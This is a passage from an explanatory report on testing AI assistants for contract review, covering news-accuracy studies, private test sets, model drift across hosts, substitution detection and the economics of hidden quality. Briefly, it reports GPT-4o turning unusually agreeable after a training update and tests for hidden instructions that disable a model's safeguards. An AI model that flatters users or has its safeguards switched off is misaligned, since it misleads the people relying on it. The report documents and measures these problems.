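Gemini's poor result came mainly from sourcing, which covers missing sources and sources that don't support the claim. The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of responses. The overall ranking is therefore far more useful to readers who want to follow up sources than to those who only want correct facts. The broadcasters also had a stake in the results, since they asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting and worry about losing readers to the assistants.

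In the study, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini made the same error. In late May 2025, each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming Francis as the pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of Francis's death.

Suzgun and colleagues ran a later comparison in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Accuracy was 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 95.0% for Grok 4, 93.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 90.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 85.0% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

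The gaps widened when the researchers added a small falsehood to the English-language questions. Grok 4 then answered 70% correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 only 19%, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers. On ordinary questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had trailed Gemini 3 Pro by only three points. Vendors have since released newer models, but someone who often misremembers the news would still learn more from a test with false premises than from the main ranking.

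### Building a private test set

A contracts office can't learn much from news questions, but it can build its own test from past work. It could use, for example, 200 contracts drawn at random from the previous year, since picking them from memory would favour unusual ones. Before running any assistant, two people should separately write down what a correct summary of each contract must say about liability, then settle their differences. The office can prevent vendors from training on the test, a known weakness of public leaderboards, by keeping it off the internet.

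Writing good test items takes a lot of care. Manrique and colleagues received 1,084 questions from law students and the project's legal team. Reviewers discarded 42 and edited 93% of the rest at least once, but the finished test still had a self-contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)".

Random sampling may yield too few contracts of a rare but important kind. The office can add extra ones, as long as it corrects for this later. Suppose half of the 200 contracts have their liability clause in a schedule, compared with 5% in normal work. An assistant misses 40 of the 100 clauses in schedules and 1 of the other 100. It fails on 20.5% of the test, but its expected failure rate in normal work is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3%.

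A test should give the assistants the same instructions as in daily use and require the same kind of output. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from a set of questions, average accuracy dropped from 87% to about 70%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. A test with yes/no questions may therefore identify the best assistant but greatly understate how often it fails at writing summaries.

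Whoever scores the summaries should not know which assistant wrote them. Automatic scoring saves time but can be wrong. Chen's first scoring program had trouble with wordy answers and misjudged the accuracy of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, by 26 percentage points. Using another language model as the scorer brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that such a scorer overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. The office should therefore check a sample of each assistant's scores by hand.

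### What 200 contracts can separate

200 contracts are about enough to tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one, by the sample-size arithmetic given earlier, and fewer may be enough if the assistants tend to fail on the same contracts. Only the contracts where exactly one assistant fails help show which is better. If the assistants were equally reliable, either one would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these contracts. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, is based on this idea.

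Suppose one assistant fails on 20 of the 200 contracts and the other on 10. The table shows how strong the evidence is for different amounts of overlap.

| Both fail | Only the first fails | Only the second fails | Chance of a split at least this uneven if they are equally reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.2% |

Overlap in failures isn't enough to show which of two very good assistants is more reliable, though. If one fails on 4 contracts and the other on 2, and the failures overlap fully, their results differ on only 2 contracts. Two equally reliable assistants that differed on 2 contracts would split them 2 to 0 half the time by chance.

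Manrique and colleagues found the same limit with 305 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than every other model, but the test could not reliably rank the next three, which scored between 85.6% and 86.9%. An office with a result like that can reasonably choose among the closely scored models on price.

### When to run the test again

A result applies only to the model, instructions and kinds of contract that the office tested, so the office should run the test again if any of these changes. Results can go out of date quickly. In the BBC's part of the news study, the share of Gemini's responses with significant accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25% between December 2024 and mid-2025, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The BBC had also switched some assistants from paid to free versions between the rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate changes in the models.

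A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the office keeps rewording its instructions until an assistant does well on the same 200 contracts, the score will start to overstate how well the assistant does on other contracts. The office can reduce this problem by setting aside some contracts for a final check and adding new ones each year. It should also repeat the test on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing, because the vendor may have changed the model without changing its name.

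## Why one model name can cover different behaviour

Retesting an assistant on a schedule makes sense only if the office knows what it tested last time, and the model's name isn't enough to identify that. A program reaches a model through an endpoint, an address that accepts requests for a named model. The company that runs the model there is its host, which may be the vendor or another company. A host can change much of what runs at that address without changing the model's name.

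### What has to stay fixed

A model version is one particular set of weights with its settings. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists other things that can affect a hosted model's behaviour, including hidden instructions, search tools, filters against misuse, serving software, hardware and the routing of requests among servers.

Even the same weights can be stored at different numerical precision. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, a form of quantization, halves the memory the weights take up. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how this affects the test scores of several older models. An 8-bit copy of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. An 8-bit copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 15.2% on a mathematics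 test, compared with 20.4% for the original.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, isolated the effect of serving software. In a task similar to the office's, a model reads documents about a medical device, gives a verdict on whether they satisfy a requirement, and quotes its evidence. Suzuki ran one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on one machine and sent it 70 such requests five times each, from eight senders at once. With software that keeps each calculation independent of the other requests on the server, all 350 answers matched earlier runs exactly. With that feature off, the answers varied on 58 of the 70 requests, and the verdict changed on 5. The feature made the run 18% longer, so a host has some reason to leave it off.

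A company can change a model's hidden instructions or reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering) without changing its weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes both kinds of change in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. It announced the change inside the product and reversed it a month later after complaints. In April, it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

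Suzuki also sent the 70 requests to seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the vendor's own endpoint and Amazon's Bedrock service. In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and route, the verdict on at least one request changed over two days. Some of this variation is ordinary random sampling, since eight combinations did not accept the setting that removes it. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the setting on both routes, yet within one day it changed the passages it cited on 11 requests through Anthropic's endpoint and on only 1 through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts within each day, but one or two, depending on the route, changed from one day to the next under the same model name, which a one-day test would have missed. Suzuki measured only repeatability, not whether the answers were correct.

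### New versions and unannounced changes

When a vendor announces a new version under a new name, users at least know that their old test results may not apply. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen of Stanford, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared versions of ChatGPT that were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Ristea and Mavroudis cite the 2023 paper as evidence that vendors change models without changing their names, but it is better evidence of what can happen to people who use a general name that the vendor moves from one version to the next.

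OpenAI's GPT-4o is a clearer case of an unannounced change. In April 2025 users noticed it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held.

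A model's hidden instructions can also change while its name stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of xAI's Grok on the social network X got a version with altered instructions. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten hosts every hour for over four months to find out how common such changes are. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked hosts about some of the changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 came from new weights and how many from new software or hardware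 without the hosts' records.

### Faults that no one intended

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in how the company ran its models:

- **Wrong servers.** From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
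- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a faulty setting sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare. A few users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.
- **Lost tokens.** A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. An earlier workaround had hidden this error. Anthropic removed the workaround after fixing a related problem, in which two steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and disagreed about which token was most probable.

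About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. Suppose an assistant normally drops 1% of liability clauses, but 10% on a wrongly configured server. A user who kept returning to that server would see a failure rate near 10%. If 0.8% of all requests were misrouted, though, the overall failure rate would rise only to 1.07%. Detecting that rise would take about 310,000 tries before the change and as many after it, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

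Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the problem. The company says the evaluations were too noisy, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where things went wrong. Early complaints looked like the usual mix of user feedback. Anthropic also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot check this.

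### One open-weight model on many hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many hosts may offer it under the same name. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports an early comparison of hosts running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On competition mathematics, six hosts each scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% and CompactifAI scored 36.7%. Azure was running old software that ignored the user's choice of reasoning effort and always used medium. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days. CompactifAI openly advertised compressed models, though it also claimed they kept the originals' accuracy.

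Hosts often improve as they gain experience with a model. Clark (2025) wrote *Provider Variance* for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. It notes that the early comparison came six days after the model's release and that most hosts had similar scores by September. But OpenRouter's records of billions of tool calls (a model's requests to use other software) showed larger differences between hosts than standard benchmarks did.

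Some differences lasted much longer. In August 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosts with reference copies that it ran on its own machines using the official weights. On a tool-calling test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old, scored 22%, while the reference copy scored 37%. On hard academic questions, the hosts of GLM-5.2 with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference result or less, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within statistical error, so a buyer can't assume that outside hosts are worse. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the firm publishes the set-up of each reference copy, which lets others repeat the comparison, and dates every result because hosts keep changing their systems.

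Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, checks other hosts against its own endpoint. Its tool sends each host a fixed set of prompts and compares when and how the model calls tools, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. In November 2025, Moonshot's endpoint made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, all in valid form, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. Moonshot competes with these hosts, and its comparison assumes its own endpoint is correct. Still, it is easy to make mistakes when setting up a model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run an earlier Kimi model on vLLM, a popular serving program. Tool calling was "broken" at first, although Moonshot's endpoint had made 1,286 calls without a formatting error. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to models so they can find such faults before release, according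 to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

Differences between hosts explain only part of the variation. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used OpenRouter to have eight models on 33 hosts classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. Depending on the model, only 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. Even if each label had only a 1% chance of coming out differently, just 37% of sentences would meet this standard. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single hosts, so staying with one host would not have removed it. When Higton, Tucker and Barrie ran models on their own hardware with random sampling turned off, the labels never varied.

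### Deliberate substitution

A host could also save money by charging for one model and secretly running a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues test this scenario but report no proven case. Clark writes that OpenRouter does not believe any of its hosts has ever lowered quality on purpose. OpenRouter sees enormous traffic, but it depends on those hosts commercially.

An honest mistake and a fraud can look the same in a model's outputs. In Zhu, Ye and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), two hosts' versions of a small Llama model clearly differed from a copy on the researchers' own machine. The cause could have been quantization, different software or another model. Proving fraud would take evidence of what the host knew, which output tests can't provide.

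### Comparing whole answers

The most direct way to check an endpoint is a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a trusted reference copy, then measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. The difference between the two sets is

D = average similarity within the endpoint's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

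If the same model produced both sets, D should be close to zero. If answers match at 20 positions on average within each set but at only 17 between the sets, D is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. To see whether chance could explain a D this large, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

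The method needs only text, but it has little power to tell similar models apart. Cai and colleagues used it to look for 8-bit copies, with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. For smaller models, it detected the copy less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. It did better with larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the copy, its detection rate again fell to about 5%.

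### Ranking answers against a reference

Zhu and colleagues' method uses the reference copy's probabilities as well as its text. The tester sends each of 100 prompts once to the endpoint and 100 times to the reference copy. To score an answer, the tester finds each token's rank in the reference copy's list of likely next tokens and averages the logarithms of those ranks. For each prompt, the tester then records where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores, as a fraction r between 0 and 1.

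If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is just one more random draw, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the n fractions depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Here rᵢ is the i-th smallest fraction, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would lie if the fractions were evenly spaced. A large ω² suggests a different model.

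This test needs 100 short requests to the endpoint, and the prompts can be ordinary enough that a host would struggle to recognise them as a test. But it also needs 10,000 answers from the tester's own copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models. Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to the substitute. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models and 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit copies. It was 0.86 to 0.90 when the host had added hidden instructions meant to disable the model's safeguards.

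A trivial formatting difference can distort the results of a test that compares text. In one comparison, the two-sample test flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it 21% of the time. The rank-based test had flagged it 19% of the time before the correction.

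### Tracking token probabilities

Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send such an endpoint the single letter "x" every hour, request one token in reply and record the log probabilities. They calculate each token's daily average, then average the absolute differences between consecutive days across all tokens. A large jump in this result suggests that the endpoint has changed. The method compares the endpoint with its own past, so it does not require a copy of the model's weights.

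They made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models and used them to compare this method with two others. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a method shows a bigger difference for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Cost of sampling once an hour for a year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole answers | $146 | 0.67 |
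| Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Tracking token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The uncertainty ranges for the algebra questions and token probabilities overlap, so the clearest advantage of tracking probabilities is its lower price. It was also better at finding very small changes, such as removing about one weight in a thousand.

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities. The method also can't tell a harmful change from a harmless one. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the displayed tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software handled text. An alert is therefore a reason to rerun a proper evaluation.

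### Why output tests miss subtle substitutions

Quantized copies behave so much like the original that their differences can't be distinguished from the ordinary differences between honest hosts. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell originals from 8-bit copies, but they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Comparing answers word for word doesn't help either. Even with random sampling turned off, none of the hosts' answers to 100 prompts exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of two models. A test strict enough to catch a subtle substitution would therefore also flag honest hosts.

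These tests measure typical behaviour, so they can miss the rare failures the office cares about. A copy that drops 2% of liability clauses instead of 1% could pass all of them, because telling those rates apart takes thousands of tries. A copy that passes may still be good enough for most purposes.

A dishonest host can make detection even harder. If it sends one request in five to the cheaper copy, the average difference shrinks to a fifth of its size, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many requests. The host can also send known benchmark questions to the genuine model, or stop returning probabilities. Asking the model what it is won't expose the substitution. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models often named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of questions about technical details such as size or precision produced a reliable answer.

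Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that can confirm which weights and software it has loaded and sign each answer. An auditor could use it to confirm that today's weights are the ones tested last month without seeing them. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way with 64 requests at once, it produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin each answer. But the user has to trust the hardware's maker, and the host has to agree to take part. Ristea and Mavroudis add that AI services don't yet have the systems they would need to manage the signing keys at commercial scale.

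### The referential security argument

Software engineers identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. They can therefore state exactly which file a security finding applies to. A hosted model's name has no such link to the configuration behind it, and the model's answers don't identify that configuration either. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a statement such as "this model refuses harmful requests" combines two claims. An evaluation supports only the first, that some configuration refused them when someone tested it. The second is that people who use the name now reach that same configuration.

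Let r(i; c) be the configuration that model name i leads to in circumstances c, such as a particular date, country or account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A finding is "bound" if the name is stable over all the circumstances where people want to use the finding, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound finding may be true, but nobody can recover the configuration it is true of.

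Without stable names, researchers who fail to reproduce a result can't tell whether the original was wrong or the model has changed. A regulator can't tell whether the public is getting the model that auditors approved, and a buyer can't safely assume that test results from one host's endpoint hold for another's. Ristea and Mavroudis cite reports from December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

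Their main evidence is a code that OpenAI attached to each answer to identify the system that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six model names and collected 37 to 223 different codes per name. No code accounted for more than 19% of any name's answers. The codes therefore can't identify a stable system, but they don't show that the model's behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what they mean and different codes may refer to servers running the same weights. For one of the six names, Chauvin and colleagues had tracked token probabilities from June to December 2025 and detected no change.

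Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, but deciding whether a difference is material requires testing behaviour again. An old evaluation still provides some evidence about today's endpoint. If requests rotate among many servers in steady proportions, a test spread over those servers measures the average behaviour that users get. Most changes are probably small, and a model that failed half its tests last month is unlikely to be excellent now. The argument against relying on old evaluations is strongest where a small change matters, as with rare failures, or where the host has a reason to hide a change.

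### Version pinning

The usual remedy is to pin the version by requesting a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 instead of the general name gpt-4o, so that the vendor can't move the user to a new version without notice. Using the API directly, rather than through a chat product, also avoids many changes to hidden instructions and default settings. Anthropic said that none of the Claude Code problems in spring 2026 affected its API.

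Pinning would not have prevented the faults of August 2025, because they arose in servers and software that a version name does not cover. The host can also change precision or filters under the same dated name, and the name gives the user no way to check that the weights are the same. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a company that routes requests among hosts, therefore describes a hosted model by eight features, including its version, its host, the time of measurement and the longest text it accepts. An office that records the version, host, date and settings with each test result can at least narrow down what changed when a later result differs.

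People keep using older versions. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B still received substantial traffic in late 2025, after newer Qwen models had come out. They suggest that users stay with a version that has passed their own tests, though they have no data on users' reasons.

An office can keep nearly everything constant by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own hardware. Suzuki's own system gave identical answers to all 700 requests over two days, but its outputs changed with a different model of graphics processor, so the hardware has to stay the same too. The office would also have to give up closed models and maintain the system itself. An unchanged model also keeps its faults, so an assistant that overlooks schedules at the back of contracts will keep overlooking them.

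## Hidden quality and the market for used cars

A host that compresses a model knows it has done so, but its users usually don't. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more about the product's quality than the buyer. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show that this asymmetry can hurt honest sellers as well as buyers, and can even drive good cars off the market. The argument fits part of the market for AI models, mainly work that users can't check and open-weight models that many hosts sell under the same name, but it fits the rest rather badly.

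### Akerlof's argument

Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and half are bad, or "lemons". A good car is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $16,000 to its owner. A lemon is worth $10,000 to a buyer and less to its owner. If buyers could tell the cars apart, every car would be sold, and each sale of a good car would leave the buyer and seller better off by a combined $4,000.

Buyers can't tell good cars from lemons, so they offer one price for any car. The average car is worth $15,000 to them, so they offer no more than that. Owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price. Buyers expect this, so they assume every car on sale is a lemon and offer at most $10,000. Only lemons sell, at lemon prices, so buyers aren't cheated. The people who lose are those who wanted to buy or sell good cars and couldn't.

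Whether good cars sell depends on how common they are and how much their owners value them. If a share q of the cars is good, buyers will pay up to 10,000 + 10,000q dollars, which reaches the owners' valuation of $16,000 when q is 60%. Good cars sell in a town where 60% of cars are good, but not where 59% are. They would also sell in the original town if their owners valued them at $14,000. *A Markovian Model Market* (2009) likewise explains that good and bad products can coexist when buyers value a product well above what it costs the seller.

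With many grades of quality, the market can vanish. Suppose owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer. If the price falls to $7,500, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than they would have to pay, so no cars sell.

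The argument requires owners to know more than buyers, because ignorance shared by both sides does not drive good products out of the market. Akerlof notes that if both sides had the same estimates of each car's quality, trade would go ahead at a price based on expected quality.

### Which AI work buyers can judge

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, by using it. The quality of a credence good may stay hidden even after use. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence good" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*.

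Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use the term "credence good" in two senses. In the first, customers can see whether the product worked but not whether they needed it. A driver knows that the car runs again, but not whether the mechanic replaced a part that was fine. In the second, customers can't judge what they received, as with food sold as organic. A host that charges for a full-precision model but runs a compressed one exploits this second kind of uncertainty.

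One AI model can be a search good, an experience good and a credence good. The office can look up its price, speed and maximum text length before paying. The code it writes is mostly an experience good, because the user can run it and see whether it works. But code that runs may still contain a security hole that nobody notices until an attacker finds it.

Medical and legal advice is mostly a credence good. A patient who follows a model's advice to wait, and recovers, may have received good advice or may have had an illness that would have passed anyway. A badly drafted clause causes no trouble unless the parties have a dispute, perhaps years later. Contract summaries are an intermediate case, because a competent reader can check them, but only by reading the contract. So the category depends on the buyer's skill and how hard it is to check the product, as well as on the product itself.

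### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei and colleagues presented the experiment mentioned earlier at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. They studied how people choose when some AI systems are lemons. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems without first seeing its answer. They then learned whether the decision was right, earned 30 coins if it was, and got a new pool of ten systems.

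Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Each pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. Those high-scoring lemons represented products that do well in tests but badly in use. A last group also saw a score for the quality of the training data, which exposed the lemons with high accuracy scores. This group had 30 members and always faced nine lemons. The other six combinations of lemon count and information shown had 50 participants each.

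The researchers assumed that a participant working alone would be right 55% of the time, which is worth 16.5 coins per decision. A good system earns 27 coins on average and a lemon 4.5. With six lemons in the pool and no information, a participant who hands over a decision picks at random, so the expected gain is

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3 coins

With accuracy scores, the participant can avoid the four lemons that score low. Four good systems and two lemons remain:

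(4/6) × 27 + (2/6) × 4.5 − 16.5 = +3 coins

By the same formula, AI stops being worth using once lemons make up about 47% of systems if users have no information, or 72% if they have accuracy scores. Accuracy scores are therefore not enough to make AI worth using when nine systems in ten are lemons.

The middle column of the table combines participants who saw accuracy scores with those who saw only names, because seeing the scores did not significantly change how often people used AI.

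| Lemons in the pool of ten | Decisions handed to AI | Extra coins per ten decisions with accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 48% | 24 |
| 9 | 33% | 8 (could be chance) |

Participants adjusted far too little to the number of lemons. With nine lemons and no full disclosure, they should have handed over almost nothing. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

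Accuracy scores helped by changing which systems participants picked. Among participants who saw only names, those facing six lemons earned about 39 fewer coins per ten decisions than those facing three. Showing accuracy scores recovered about 25 of those coins. The benefit was smaller with nine lemons, partly because the study's design then made three of the four high-scoring systems lemons.

Fully informed participants could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 of the roughly 810 coins they could have expected from handing over every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as explanations, but did not test them. Low use of AI is therefore a poor sign of a lemons problem, since people held back even when they could identify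 every lemon.

The experiment covers only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument. Prices were fixed and there were no real sellers, so no good system could leave the market. The pool was constantly renewed, so reputations could not form. The lemons were also extreme, since a system that is right 15% of the time on a yes/no question does much worse than a coin toss. The office, by contrast, is choosing among assistants that may differ by a percentage point or two.

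### Where the comparison with cars holds

The owner of a used car knows how it has behaved on the roads where the buyer will drive it, but an AI vendor doesn't know how often its model fails on a particular buyer's contracts. The buyer doesn't know either, so Akerlof's argument applies only to what the vendor knows and the buyer doesn't, such as internal test results.

Withdrawal also works differently, because the owner of a good car can keep driving it, while a vendor that has already paid to train a reliable model gains nothing by leaving it unused. The vendor will therefore sell at any price that covers the cost of running the model. Any damage would come earlier, when the vendor decides how much to spend on reliability. Akerlof observes that when buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers. If a vendor halved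 its rate of dropped clauses and nobody noticed, AI summaries in general would become slightly more trustworthy, but the vendor could not charge more. It would do better to spend the money on speed or a pleasant style, which users can see.

The closest match to the used-car market is the trade in open-weight models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 27 companies hosting models in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 offering some of the same models (*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). Suppose an honest host spends $1.00 to process a million tokens, and a host that compresses the model spends $0.70. If users can't tell the two apart, competition pushes the price towards $0.70, and the honest host must compress too or leave. But in the tests described earlier, Artificial Analysis found that most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference copy, so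 this pressure has not driven out the good hosts of that model.

### Reputation and repeat purchase

One objection to the comparison with used cars is that AI vendors have reputations to protect and customers who come back every day, unlike a stranger selling one car. Akerlof lists brand names among the remedies for hidden quality, because a disappointed buyer can retaliate by not buying again.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out the price at which this threat is enough to keep a seller honest. Let p be the price, c the cost of a good product, c₀ the cost of the worst product the seller could get away with, and r the interest rate per period. A seller with a good name can cut quality, earn p − c₀ once and leave the market. Or it can stay honest and earn p − c in every period, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. Honesty pays if the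 second amount is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to

p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

So a good product must sell for more than it costs to make, because otherwise the seller would lose nothing by cutting quality. If buyers fail to see the true quality in a given period with probability γ, then r/(1 − γ) replaces r in the formula.

Suppose a reliable assistant costs $10 per user per month to provide, an unreliable one costs $6, and the interest rate is 1% a month. If users always notice a drop in quality within a month, a premium of 4 cents is enough to keep the vendor honest. If they have a 99% chance of missing it each month, the premium has to be $4. At 99.9% it has to be $40, for a total price of $50. Relying on reputation is therefore much more expensive when failures are rare and users tend to miss them.

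Dulleck and colleagues tested reputation in an experiment with 936 participants. Sellers knew whether each buyer needed a high-quality or a low-quality product, but buyers didn't. When sellers were anonymous and free to supply and charge what they liked, 45% of possible trades took place, and buyers who needed high quality got low quality 53% of the time. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, trade rose to 63%, but buyers who needed high quality still got low quality about as often (56%). Letting buyers choose among anonymous sellers lowered prices without making the market more efficient. Requiring sellers to supply sufficient quality worked far better, raising the share of possible gains the market achieved from 18% to 84%.

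Reputation did make trade in experience goods more efficient in an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, Dulleck and colleagues report. One would therefore expect it to discipline vendors better on code than on legal advice. Some sellers are also honest without any pressure. In the anonymous market, 27% supplied the right quality in all 16 rounds.

AI vendors face a pressure that was missing from the experiment, where buyers knew only their own history. AI users can share complaints, and experts and laypeople often use the same model. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. A surgeon can treat an informed patient differently, but if a vendor stops its model from dropping clauses in order to keep lawyers as customers, every tenant who uses the same model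 to read a lease benefits too. This protection weakens if the vendor gives free users a cheaper model.

Buyers learn less from repeat purchases than it might seem, because a year's summaries are too few to tell two good assistants apart, as calculated earlier.

### Free trials and expert reviews

Most vendors let people try a model for free, while a used-car dealer can offer only a short test drive. How much people learn from a trial depends on whether they find out the right answers. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) had participants estimate the number of dots in 16 images, each time with advice from an algorithm. The algorithm sampled only the edges of the image, where dots were sparse, so its estimates were much too low. Participants made better estimates when they were shown the true number after each round. Explaining how the algorithm worked made them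 follow it less but did not improve their estimates. Similarly, an office trying out a contract assistant learns much more if it checks the summaries against the contracts than if it only reads the summaries.

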